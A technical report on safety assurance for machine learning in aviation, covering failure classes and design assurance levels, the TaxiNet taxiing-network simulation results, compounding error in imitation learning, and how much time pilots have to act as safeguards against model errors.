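# Assurance requirements for machine learning in safety-critical real-time control, with aviation as the case

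## Background: machine learning in flight and on the ground

In machine learning, an algorithm sets a program's behaviour from example data, instead of a programmer writing the rules. The result is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units (neurons) and the numerical weights that connect them. The network turns an input, such as a camera image or sensor readings, into an output, such as a label, an estimate or a command. In aviation, a model like this can act on an aircraft in flight or process recorded data on the ground afterwards. Errors cause harm differently in the two cases, and people have very different amounts of time to catch them. The two uses therefore need different assurance, meaning the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its use.

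### Control, advice and analysis

In real-time control, a model's output changes what a vehicle or process does within a fixed deadline, and a person has little or no time to check it. In offline analysis, a model processes recorded data, and people have time to check the result before acting on it. Advisory functions lie between the two. They give an operator live information or advice, which the operator may follow or ignore.

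Collision avoidance is the best-studied aviation example of machine learning in control. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the intended successor to the system that now warns airline pilots of nearby traffic. Its designers computed the logic in advance as a table, which holds a score for every possible manoeuvre in every encounter the table covers. In flight, the system picks the manoeuvre with the highest score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the raw table as hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal version that engineers had thinned by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. A neural network trained to reproduce the table needs far less memory.

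HCAS is an open-source demonstration of such a network for the horizontal case. Its inputs are the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds (which the demonstration holds fixed), the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. Its output is one of five instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. HCAS and its vertical counterpart, VCAS, are proofs of concept, not flight products. The function belongs with real-time control, even though the industry calls its output an "advisory". A pilot has seconds to respond and cannot recompute the answer, and a wrong answer could turn the aircraft towards the intruder.

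The Recommended Cruise Level tool from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace is closer to a true advisory function. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes it as a simple aid that proposes the best cruise altitude, using a compact neural network instead of a more computationally demanding algorithm. The pilot can compare the proposal with the flight plan and can ignore it. Collins chose the function because it was modest. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Collins engineer Kyle Ford told a conference panel that it added no new capability and served to test the approval path, which took more than a year of work with the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

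The standard offline use of machine learning is to search recorded flights for signs of trouble. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the method in general terms. An algorithm sorts the data into clusters with similar characteristics, and records that fit no cluster, or are unusual within one, may reveal an unexpected scenario or an oversight. For example, if the algorithm flagged several unusually fast approaches to one runway, an analyst could replay the recordings, check the sensors and talk to the crews before anyone changed a procedure. The FAA considers this search for accident precursors the most mature use of machine learning in safety work and gives it the highest initial priority.

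### How aviation grades failures

Safety rules for large aircraft start from the failure condition, which is an effect of a malfunction on the aircraft and the people in or around it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply with the main US rule for aircraft systems, sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets an allowable frequency for each. It accompanies a revision of that rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The last column of the table below gives the design assurance level for each class.

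| Class | Typical effect | Allowable frequency | Average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
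| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | No requirement | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure for catastrophic conditions comes from simple division. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) from all of an aircraft's systems together. It then assumes, as a round number, that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The FAA also treats the numbers as guidelines, and meeting them is some evidence of compliance but not always enough. The rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is.

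Engineers can use probabilities for parts that wear out or break, because they can measure how often this happens. A software mistake, by contrast, is present from the first flight and shows whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. The FAA classes such a mistake as an error, not a failure, and concedes in its circular that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical. No one could fly long enough to measure the error rate either, since a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years. The regulator therefore accepts disciplined development as the way to keep errors down in complex systems, with more rigour where the consequences are worse.

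A design assurance level (DAL) is the grade of that rigour, from A, the most demanding, to E. It sets how much development evidence a function or item needs, and how much of the checking must be independent. The choice of DAL depends on the design of the surrounding system as well as on the row of the table. A DAL is not an error rate, and a model's accuracy cannot be converted into one. The better networks that Christensen and colleagues trained reproduce at least 97% of the collision-avoidance table. That figure does not show how many flight hours pass between wrong instructions, which depends on how often real encounters fall in the part they do not reproduce.

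Four documents carry most of this system:

- SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of whole aircraft and their systems, including checks that the requirements are right and that the design meets them.
- SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) describes the safety assessment, the analysis that identifies failure conditions and judges how severe and how likely they are.
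- DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, covers airborne software.
- DO-254, also from RTCA, covers airborne electronic hardware, which would include a specialised chip for running a neural network.

### Tracing a requirement to code and tests

The FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the circular that accepts DO-178C, describes the standard's guidance as objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. The standard does not prescribe how to write a program. Traceability connects the pieces of evidence.

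For example, a project might require the system to sound a warning when the landing gear is up below 500 feet. Engineers refine this into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, then write the code. They write the tests from the requirements, not from the code. Records link all of these in both directions, so a reviewer can find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

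Engineers then check that every requirement has tests and measure structural coverage, which is the parts of the code those tests ran. A line that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. The strictest version, modified condition/decision coverage, also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the gear warning, three cases would be enough: gear up at 400 feet (warning), gear down at 400 feet (no warning) and gear up at 600 feet (no warning).

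### Why a trained network does not fit

SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed how well existing standards apply to machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods cannot provide enough confidence on their own. Traceability and structural coverage both fail, for different reasons.

Traceability breaks because nobody writes the step between the requirement and the code. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples closely enough. The FAA notes in its roadmap that a designer normally derives the low-level requirements and justifies them against the level above, but with machine learning the low-level requirements are the trained model itself, perhaps thousands of weights performing basic arithmetic. Two neighbouring layers of 50 neurons each, a size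 typical of the collision-avoidance networks, are connected by 2,500 weights. No single weight represents "turn left if the intruder is on the right", and changing one may affect the score of every manoeuvre.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by treating the weights as data under DO-178C, which has a category for configuration tables and similar files that change what software does without changing its code. The developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the weights. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, judge this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for a large network.

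Structural coverage, by contrast, is too easy to achieve. A network's code is mostly a short loop that multiplies, adds and passes the result to the next layer. Many networks also contain one decision, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With hundreds of neurons, a single input will almost certainly produce both signs and so exercise both branches. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one randomly chosen test input achieved 100% code coverage. Full coverage therefore does not show whether a network has an unintended function, because its behaviour is determined by the weights rather than the branches.

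How much this matters depends on the DAL. Dmitriev and colleagues propose using the trained model as the low-level requirements for the software process. DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at level D, so by their analysis a frozen network can meet every remaining objective. At level C and above, those objectives apply and the gap remains.

Some engineers think the difficulty is overstated. In Evans's report, Ford argues that developers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever the technique behind it. This is persuasive where there is an independent right answer to compare with. The cruise-level network can be compared with the algorithm it stands in for, and HCAS with the table it stands in for, which researchers have done by mathematical proof as well as by testing. Ford's argument is much less persuasive for a camera system that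 must spot obstacles on a runway, because nobody can write down everything an obstacle might look like, and a test set contains only the images that someone thought to collect.

### Training, inference and frozen models

An algorithm sets a model's weights during training, and the trained model then runs on new input during inference. For an aircraft, training usually happens on powerful computers on the ground and inference on modest avionics hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that moving the model from one to the other can introduce subtle discrepancies, so developers have to show that the installed model still behaves like the one they trained.

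Current proposals centre on models whose developers freeze the weights before use. The FAA's roadmap calls these "learned" systems and distinguishes them from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. Freezing the weights gives the regulator a fixed version to examine and makes the model repeatable. In Ford's words, "Same input, same output every time." A frozen model can still be wrong, and it will then make the same error on every flight where the same input occurs. Developers may still collect data in service and retrain, but each new version has to go through assurance again.

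A model that learns in flight has no fixed version, and it may adapt in ways that make it worse. In 2024 the FAA gave the assurance of such systems a lower priority and expected it to remain in early research for more than three years. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) carried out before use. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a June 2026 concept paper extends that scope to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Before flight, a developer can freeze a model trained this way, like any other.

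Ground systems have more latitude than airborne ones. The FAA's roadmap mentions maintenance tools that keep learning as data comes in. With these tools, a person can compare the new version's output with the old version's before acting on either.

### Where civil aviation uses machine learning in 2026

Most uses are on the ground. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* describes airlines using models to adjust schedules and to help dispatchers weigh weather, winds, fuel and traffic when choosing a route. Maintenance is among the most practical applications. A slight rise in engine vibration might not prompt action on its own, but combined with records from similar aircraft it can show that a part needs inspection. Image-recognition software marks possible dents, cracks or lightning damage in photographs of an aircraft's skin, often taken by drones,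 for a human inspector to assess.

There are few examples in the air. Besides the cruise-level function, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, mentioned an AI-based traffic-detection system that might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, uses machine learning for three functions in its autonomy system: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. In one demonstration, its taxiing aircraft detected an unexpected object ahead and stopped without pilot input.

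## Tracing how a model's errors cause harm

A hazard analysis for a machine-learning function starts from a wrong output and follows it through the rest of the system until something corrects it or it becomes a failure condition. The error can take seconds to pass through software and actuators in real-time control, or months to pass through analysts, managers and written rules in offline analysis.

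### From a wrong output to a failure condition

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) assesses hazards in a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway. Neural networks use the images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and the flight management system and autopilot use these estimates to steer. The researchers assume level A for the function and look for failures in the whole system, the perception subsystems and the networks.

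Suppose one network estimates that the aircraft is 3 m right of the centreline when it is actually on the centreline. The perception subsystem passes the estimate on, and the autopilot steers left. At walking pace, the aircraft wanders and the crew notices. Just after touchdown, at perhaps 70 m/s, the same error could take the aircraft off the runway. The severity of the error therefore depends on the aircraft's speed, the width of the runway, the estimates from the other cameras and whether a pilot has time to take over.

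Analysts can also work backwards and ask how large an error must be, and how long it must last, to cause a given effect. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, is simple enough to do this by hand. In the version that Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, simulated, the aircraft moves at 5 m/s and the steering command depends on

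−0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the network's estimate of the distance from the centreline in metres and θ is its estimate of the heading error in degrees. One bad estimate hardly matters, because the next image shows the aircraft's real position and the controller corrects the course. A persistent error gets no such correction. If the estimate of p is always 2 m too high, the controller settles where the estimate is zero, which is 2 m to the other side of the centreline. A heading estimate that is always 3° off displaces the aircraft by about 1.8 m (0.44 × 3 ÷ 0.74). Boeing required the system to stay within 1.5 m, according to Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, so either error would break the requirement.

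An average error over a test set doesn't show whether the bad estimates are scattered or consecutive. A hundred bad estimates scattered over 10,000 images might have no visible effect, while the same hundred in a row, on one shaded stretch of runway, could steer the aircraft well off course.

Engineers have a standard list of faults for a valve, such as stuck open and stuck closed, but no settled equivalent for a neural network. In the NASA talk *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat named two open needs: working out what characterises a machine-learning failure, and how to represent one in a safety analysis. A practical substitute is to list what the next component might receive: a wrong value, a constant offset, a late value, no value, a value that flips back and forth, or a plausible value in conditions the model was never meant for. Analysts should also record what it does not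 receive. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information about uncertainty can disappear at every boundary between sensor and action. For example, TaxiNet's controller receives two numbers and no indication of how dim the image was.

Once the trace is complete, someone has to argue that the result is acceptable. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, gives three possible arguments: the rest of the system tolerates the failure, another component or a person stops it from causing harm, or the model prevents larger risks than it creates. The last argument is hard to make in aviation when the effect is catastrophic, because aviation rules forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition.

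### A taxiing network under changed conditions

Fremont's team, which included Boeing engineers, tested TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing did not tell its university partners which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data. The team varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. Each run lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and pointed up to 30° away from the centreline's direction. It had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m of the centreline and then had to stay within that distance.

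In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. The researchers then reran the failed cases with the true position in place of the network's estimates. All of them passed, which showed that the network had caused the failures, not the steering controller.

Three causes stood out:

- In the early morning, dim light led to consistently poor tracking.
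- About 1,450 m along the runway, a crossing runway interrupted the painted markings, and the aircraft veered off completely.
- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic performance disappeared.

They retrained the network on new images, keeping the size of the training set the same.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
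|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of varied conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network did better at the crossing but worse on the rest of the runway. In a separate attempt, the team added crossing images to the random sample and trained further, and the share of successful runs fell from 82% to 73%. Adelard warns more generally that a change to the data can introduce errors that seem unrelated to it, so developers need to repeat far more of the testing than they would after an ordinary software fix.

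TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy, and these percentages do not predict how often a finished product would fail. The evidence about causes is much stronger, because the researchers could remove a shadow and change nothing else. None of the conditions was unusual.

A developer also cannot rely on testing only the conditions that look hardest. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a starting position from which the aircraft taxied correctly in the morning but left the runway at night. In another case, a strip painted along the side of the runway caused wrong estimates by day, and the aircraft did better at night because the camera could not detect the strip.

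### When a model's own actions lead it astray

Developers often train a controller by imitation, recording an expert and training the model to choose the same action in each situation. The recordings cover only the situations the expert encountered. After one mistake, the model may face a situation unlike any in its training data, which makes a second mistake more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the model's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If mistakes had no influence on later inputs, they would add at most εT to the expected cost. In a control loop, the limit is

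J(model) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost of a run. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is 1 without compounding and up to 100 with it.

A cost of 100 is the highest possible for a run, since each of the 100 steps can cost at most 1. An average error of 1% over 100 steps allows one mistake per run. If that mistake always comes at the first step and the model never recovers, every step can go wrong. If each step instead carries a separate 1% chance of the first mistake, and the model still can't recover, the expected cost is about 37. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from sequence prediction whose exact formula gives about 29 mistakes for the same error rate and number of steps. All three results are far above 1.

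The bound assumes that the model learns only from the expert's own runs. It is also a worst case over all possible tasks, so it does not account for a vehicle that tends to return to its course. For example, the centreline is usually still visible from a taxiing aircraft that has drifted half a metre.

Training on corrected trajectories changes the bound. In the method that Ross and colleagues call DAgger (dataset aggregation), the model first learns from the expert and then controls the vehicle itself. The expert labels each situation the model reached with the action the model should have taken. Developers add these examples to the training set, retrain the model and repeat the process. The extra cost is then at most about uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the same ε and T, the main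 term is 1 if u is 1, and 5 if u is 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is 100, the main term is also 100, and the bound doesn't improve.

In the new bound, ε is the error rate in situations that the model itself reaches, so a developer cannot measure it by testing the model on the expert's recordings. The guarantee also requires a number of training rounds that grows roughly with uT.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that an imitator's total error can be limited to growth in proportion to T without any corrections. Their result requires a deterministic expert, a model that could in principle represent the expert exactly and applies one rule throughout the run, and a training score called log loss, which heavily penalises giving the expert's actual choice a low probability. Error can grow much faster when actions vary continuously, as steering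 angles and speeds do. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control tasks in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with T, even though the system damps out disturbances. They found ways to avoid this, such as committing to several actions at a time or using demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

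A drone controller can closely match an expert's recorded flights and still fail its missions. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a controller on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through simulated forests. On recordings not used in training, it chose the same type of manoeuvre as the expert in 98.0% of frames, with a typical velocity error of 0.02 m/s. It then failed all 60 test missions, crashing in about half and running out of time in the rest.

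The controller had learned to repeat its last command, which was one of its inputs. An expert's command rarely changes much from one moment to the next, so copying scored almost perfectly on recordings. When Lee swapped in the last command from a different frame, the output changed by 0.85 m/s, while swapping the camera image changed it by 0.01 m/s. Retraining the controller without the last command did not help, because it copied the measured velocity instead.

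One round of training on corrected trajectories raised success to 38 of 180 missions (21.1%). Further rounds and changes to the training recipe gave success rates between 11.1% and 15.6%. In situations the controllers themselves had reached, the velocity error stayed near 0.5 m/s, about 25 times the original error on recordings. Part of the reason may be that the camera images sometimes did not show what the model had to learn to avoid. In 34% of frames from one set of the learner's flights, the expert's correction pointed where the camera had no usable view, compared with 3.7% on the expert's own flights.

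Lee trained each recipe only once, and only in simulation, so the ranking of the recipes is uncertain, but the offline test clearly failed. That failure matters for assurance because developers often rely in practice on held-out data to evaluate a network, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026).

### Delay, oscillation and shared causes

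An output can be correct and still cause harm if it arrives late. At 5 m/s, an aircraft moves 2.5 m during a half-second delay, so the steering command is meant for a position the aircraft has already left. The vehicle adds its own delay. Lee's simulated drone took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a new command. If no output arrives, the next component might hold the last command, stop the vehicle or hand control to something else. These responses have different effects, so the analysis needs a separate line for each.

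Oscillation can come from delay, when each correction arrives after the need for it has passed, or from the model itself. Adelard warns that a network may be so sensitive to noise that its output swings while the true signal is constant. In a collision-avoidance network like HCAS, two bearing readings a fraction of a degree apart could fall on either side of the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right". Either turn might be safe if completed, but if the instruction kept alternating, the aircraft could carry on almost straight towards the intruder. A test that scores one input at a time would miss the alternation.

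Every model has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. An ordinary network still produces an output outside those conditions, and the output may look no different from a good one. At the runway crossing, TaxiNet kept sending the controller a distance and a heading. The controller received no signal that these estimates were less reliable than those from a clearly marked stretch, so it used them and steered the aircraft off the runway.

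Redundancy is the usual defence against a failed part, but copies of a model share its mistakes. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a model responds consistently to similar inputs, so if fog causes an error in one of three copies, the other two are likely to make it too. Suppose each of three channels is wrong on one landing in a thousand. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one landing in a billion. If just 1% of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects all three, all three are wrong on about one landing in 100,000, or 10,000 times as often. Separate cameras help with a dirty lens, but not with low sun or a gap in shared training data.

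An attacker can deliberately introduce a common cause of errors. Chakraborty and colleagues describe how small, calculated changes to an image can produce large errors in a network's output. Putting paint or tape on a runway would probably be easier than altering the camera feed. The side strip that disturbed one taxiing network shows that an ordinary marking can be enough. Fremont's team, however, dropped a simulated tyre mark from its tests because the effect was negligible. An attacker can keep trying, so the analyst cannot argue that a harmful combination of light, position and paint is too improbable to matter.

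### How errors in offline analysis reach aircraft

For a model used in offline analysis, tracing starts with the decision that the output informs and covers who makes that decision, what other evidence they have, how many aircraft it affects and when someone will next review it. Adelard gives logging and diagnostics as examples of functions that can affect safety through the person who reads them, even when they have no connection to a plant's controls.

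The simplest error is a missed signal. Analysts can check a false alarm, but if a model searching recorded flights for unusual approaches overlooks a dangerous one, nothing prompts them to open the recording. Adelard therefore rates omissions and bias as much harder to spot than plainly incorrect information.

Ranking errors can have the same effect. Suppose a model flags 500 flights a month and analysts have time to review only the top 50. If the model ranks a real accident precursor 200th, no analyst will look at that flight, even though a test that counts detections will record a success.

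Leakage makes a model seem better than it is. It occurs when the training data contain information that reveals the test answers or that will not be available in real use. For example, a model meant to predict engine faults might learn from a repair code that mechanics enter only after finding the fault. Brat describes a subtler form in video. Frames taken close together are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the test images into the training set and inflates the measured accuracy. His group at NASA instead divided the video into blocks and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks. Leakage can also distort the tests of a control model, but flying that model in a simulator will probably expose the weakness. An offline model may have no comparable test, and its users may keep trusting the inflated score.

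Biased reporting distorts the records used to train a model. Suppose two airlines each have 100 unstable approaches in a year, and crews report 60 at the first and 20 at the second. A model trained on the reports will rate the first airline as three times as dangerous, although the real difference may be that its crews trust the reporting system more. If managers respond by scrutinising those crews more harshly, they may report less, and the next version of the model will then rate the airline as safer even though its approaches have not improved.

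Drift is a change in the incoming data after training. Adelard lists causes ranging from major changes in operation to the slow degradation of a sensor. Drift may show up as worse steering in a control system, or as fewer alerts from an analysis tool, which can be mistaken for an improvement.

The most serious errors are those that become rules. For example, a model's output might wrongly indicate that a part can go twice as long between inspections, and an airline might apply the new interval to 300 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. If the change adds one hazardous failure per million flight hours, the fleet can expect about one extra failure a year (300 × 3,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.9). The added risk alone is ten times the guideline for a hazardous condition. Yet a single aircraft would fly for more than 300 years, on average, before it had one of these extra failures. A mistaken training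 rule can similarly spread a wrong technique to every crew trained under it.

The delay gives people a chance to stop the error, as long as somebody checks the finding before it becomes a rule.

| | Real-time control | Offline analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often seconds from wrong output to physical effect | Usually weeks to years, because people must first act on the finding |
| Reach | Usually one aircraft, or one encounter, per event; the same flaw can recur across the fleet | Every aircraft or crew that follows the resulting rule |
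| Detectability | Often visible as a deviation, though sometimes too late to correct | Low for missed signals and drift; harm may appear only in fleet statistics |
| Reversibility | Good for small deviations with room to recover; none after a collision | Good before anyone acts; later, the operator can withdraw the rule, but wear and learned habits remain |

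## Deciding what the human operator must do

Many hazard analyses rely on a person to catch the system's errors. For example, analysts may rate the effect of a network misjudging the runway as minor because the pilot will notice and take over. That assumption needs evidence as much as the network does. A person counts as a safeguard only if they can catch that particular error in the time available on an ordinary working day.

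### Checking whether a person can be a safeguard

The check covers one error at a time, because a pilot who would easily notice a frozen display may be unable to detect a wrong but plausible number.

1. List what the person must notice, understand, decide and do. Beside each item, write down the information they would use and where it comes from. If the only sign of the error is the model's own output, the person cannot notice it, and the check ends there.
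2. Add up the time for each item, including the time the aircraft takes to respond.
3. Compare the total with the time before harm. Use a slow pilot, not an average one, and the shortest time that the operating conditions allow.
4. Test the result with representative operators. They should be ordinary airline pilots, not test pilots, and should face every alarm the real fault would cause without knowing what is about to fail.

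The comparison in step 3 is

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(aircraft) < t(harm)

The camera-based system keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. At 70 m/s, a heading error of 2° moves the aircraft sideways at about 2.4 m/s. If the wheels start 17 m from the runway edge, they reach it in about 7 seconds. If the crew needs 2 seconds to notice the drift, 1 to realise that the system is at fault, 1 to decide and 1 to take over, and the aircraft needs 2 to straighten, recovery also takes 7 seconds. That leaves no margin, so the crew is not a safeguard. At a taxiing speed of 5 m/s, the same heading error takes about 97 seconds to bring the wheels to the edge, which gives the crew ample time.

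Step 4 can show that a role is unrealistic, but not that people almost never fail in it. If 30 pilots all respond correctly, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 pilots with no failures. EASA, summarising its existing guidance on cockpit design, says that the probability of crew error is impossible to predict. This limits how far a crew's expected response can justify a lower DAL.

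### EASA's levels of authority

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority the human operator keeps. Its 2024 concept paper draws on a model that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which divides automation into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The concept paper defines levels 1 to 3. A conference paper by EASA (2026) also describes a level 0, for systems that have no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision. The examples in the table come from EASA, except the one for level 0, which is an illustration.

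| Level | What the system does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Not involved | Software that sorts engine-sensor data |
| 1A | Improves the information a person receives | Full | A display that makes nearby traffic easier to detect |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Full | An assistant that proposes a diversion route |
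| 2A | Acts automatically while a person directs it and can check every decision | Full | Automatic set-up of the aircraft for landing |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with a person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot beside a single human pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and a person can override it after an alert | Limited | A fleet of drones under one operator, who can end a flight |
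| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | A fully autonomous flight |

A system is at level 2 rather than level 1 if it can select and carry out actions itself. The person must be able to intervene in every action at level 2, but at level 3A they can override the system only where safety or security requires it. EASA tells developers to classify the whole task that the person and the system share, and to choose the higher level if in doubt.

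The 2024 guidance stops at level 2. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends it to level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft allows for "delegated oversight", in which an independent system takes over the monitoring.

A level does not indicate how much time the person has. On a plain reading of the definitions, a collision-avoidance network like HCAS is level 1B if the pilot flies the turn it proposes, and so is an assistant that suggests a diversion airport an hour before the aircraft needs one. The pilot has full authority in both cases but has time to question only the second suggestion. The Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial has developed a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options, and AVweb quotes the company as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker". That describes the pilot's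 authority, but a safety case would also need to state how much time the pilot has to decide.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

"Human oversight" can mean approving each action, supervising with the power to intervene, or reviewing afterwards. The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, the action is blocked under the first arrangement but goes ahead under the other two.

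Requiring a person to approve each action is a strong safeguard when the system can safely wait for an answer. EASA bases one of its objectives on the cockpit rule that a second person confirms certain actions, so the system must ask for a cross-check and leave time for a refusal. Requiring approval adds a hazard when waiting is dangerous, as when two aircraft on a collision course keep getting closer while the system waits.

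A supervised system carries on unless someone stops it. At levels 2A and 2B, the operator must watch actively and notice errors that may come without warning. At level 3A, the operator responds to alerts, so safety also depends on the alerting function. If an operator supervises ten drones and one drifts off course without triggering an alert, the power to end its flight is of little use.

Reviewing a flight afterwards cannot prevent harm on that flight, but it can protect later ones. In offline analysis, the same check can be both a review and an approval, as when an analyst checks a finding from past flights before the airline changes a procedure because of it.

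### A time budget for a collision alert

Airliners now carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is conventional software. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory prepares the crew and helps them look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. According to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude, and the traffic advisory comes 10 to 15 seconds before that.

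TCAS times its instructions for a standard pilot, who is assumed to start manoeuvring after 5 seconds and accelerate vertically at 0.25 g, or about 8 ft/s². If the system then changes its instruction, the standard pilot is assumed to respond after 2.5 seconds and accelerate at 0.35 g (Londner and Moss, 2017, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*).

Suppose an aircraft is in level flight at 8,000 feet, and the system tells the crew to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 ft/s). At this altitude, the crew has 25 seconds.

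- For the first 5 seconds, the crew notices the alert, understands it and decides to act, and the aircraft stays level.
- Over the next 3.1 seconds (25 ÷ 8), the aircraft builds up to the required rate and gains 39 feet.
- In the remaining 16.9 seconds, it climbs another 422 feet.

The total is 461 feet, and each extra second of delay adds 25 feet. The table shows the same calculation for other altitudes and for a pilot who takes twice as long to start.

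| Altitude | Time from alert to closest approach | Height gained after a 5 s delay | Height gained after a 10 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 15 s | 211 ft | 86 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 25 s | 461 ft | 336 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 35 s | 711 ft | 586 ft |

According to FAA slides, the system aims for 300 to 700 feet of vertical distance. At medium and high altitude, the standard pilot can achieve that alone, even when starting at the same height as the other aircraft. At low altitude, the standard pilot also needs an existing height difference or needs the other aircraft to move the opposite way. The slow pilot at low altitude gains less than 100 feet. These studies define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

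### How pilots respond in practice

Londner and Moss compared the assumption with radar recordings of 80,955 alerts in US airspace between 2008 and 2016. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, a lenient test since the instruction was for 1,500 feet per minute. Pilots complied in only 56% of cases. Outside approaches to parallel runways, they complied in 62% of cases, but in only 47% when the instruction reversed the aircraft's existing climb or descent. On parallel approaches, they complied with 7% of reversals. Nearly all of those reversals were instructions to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing.

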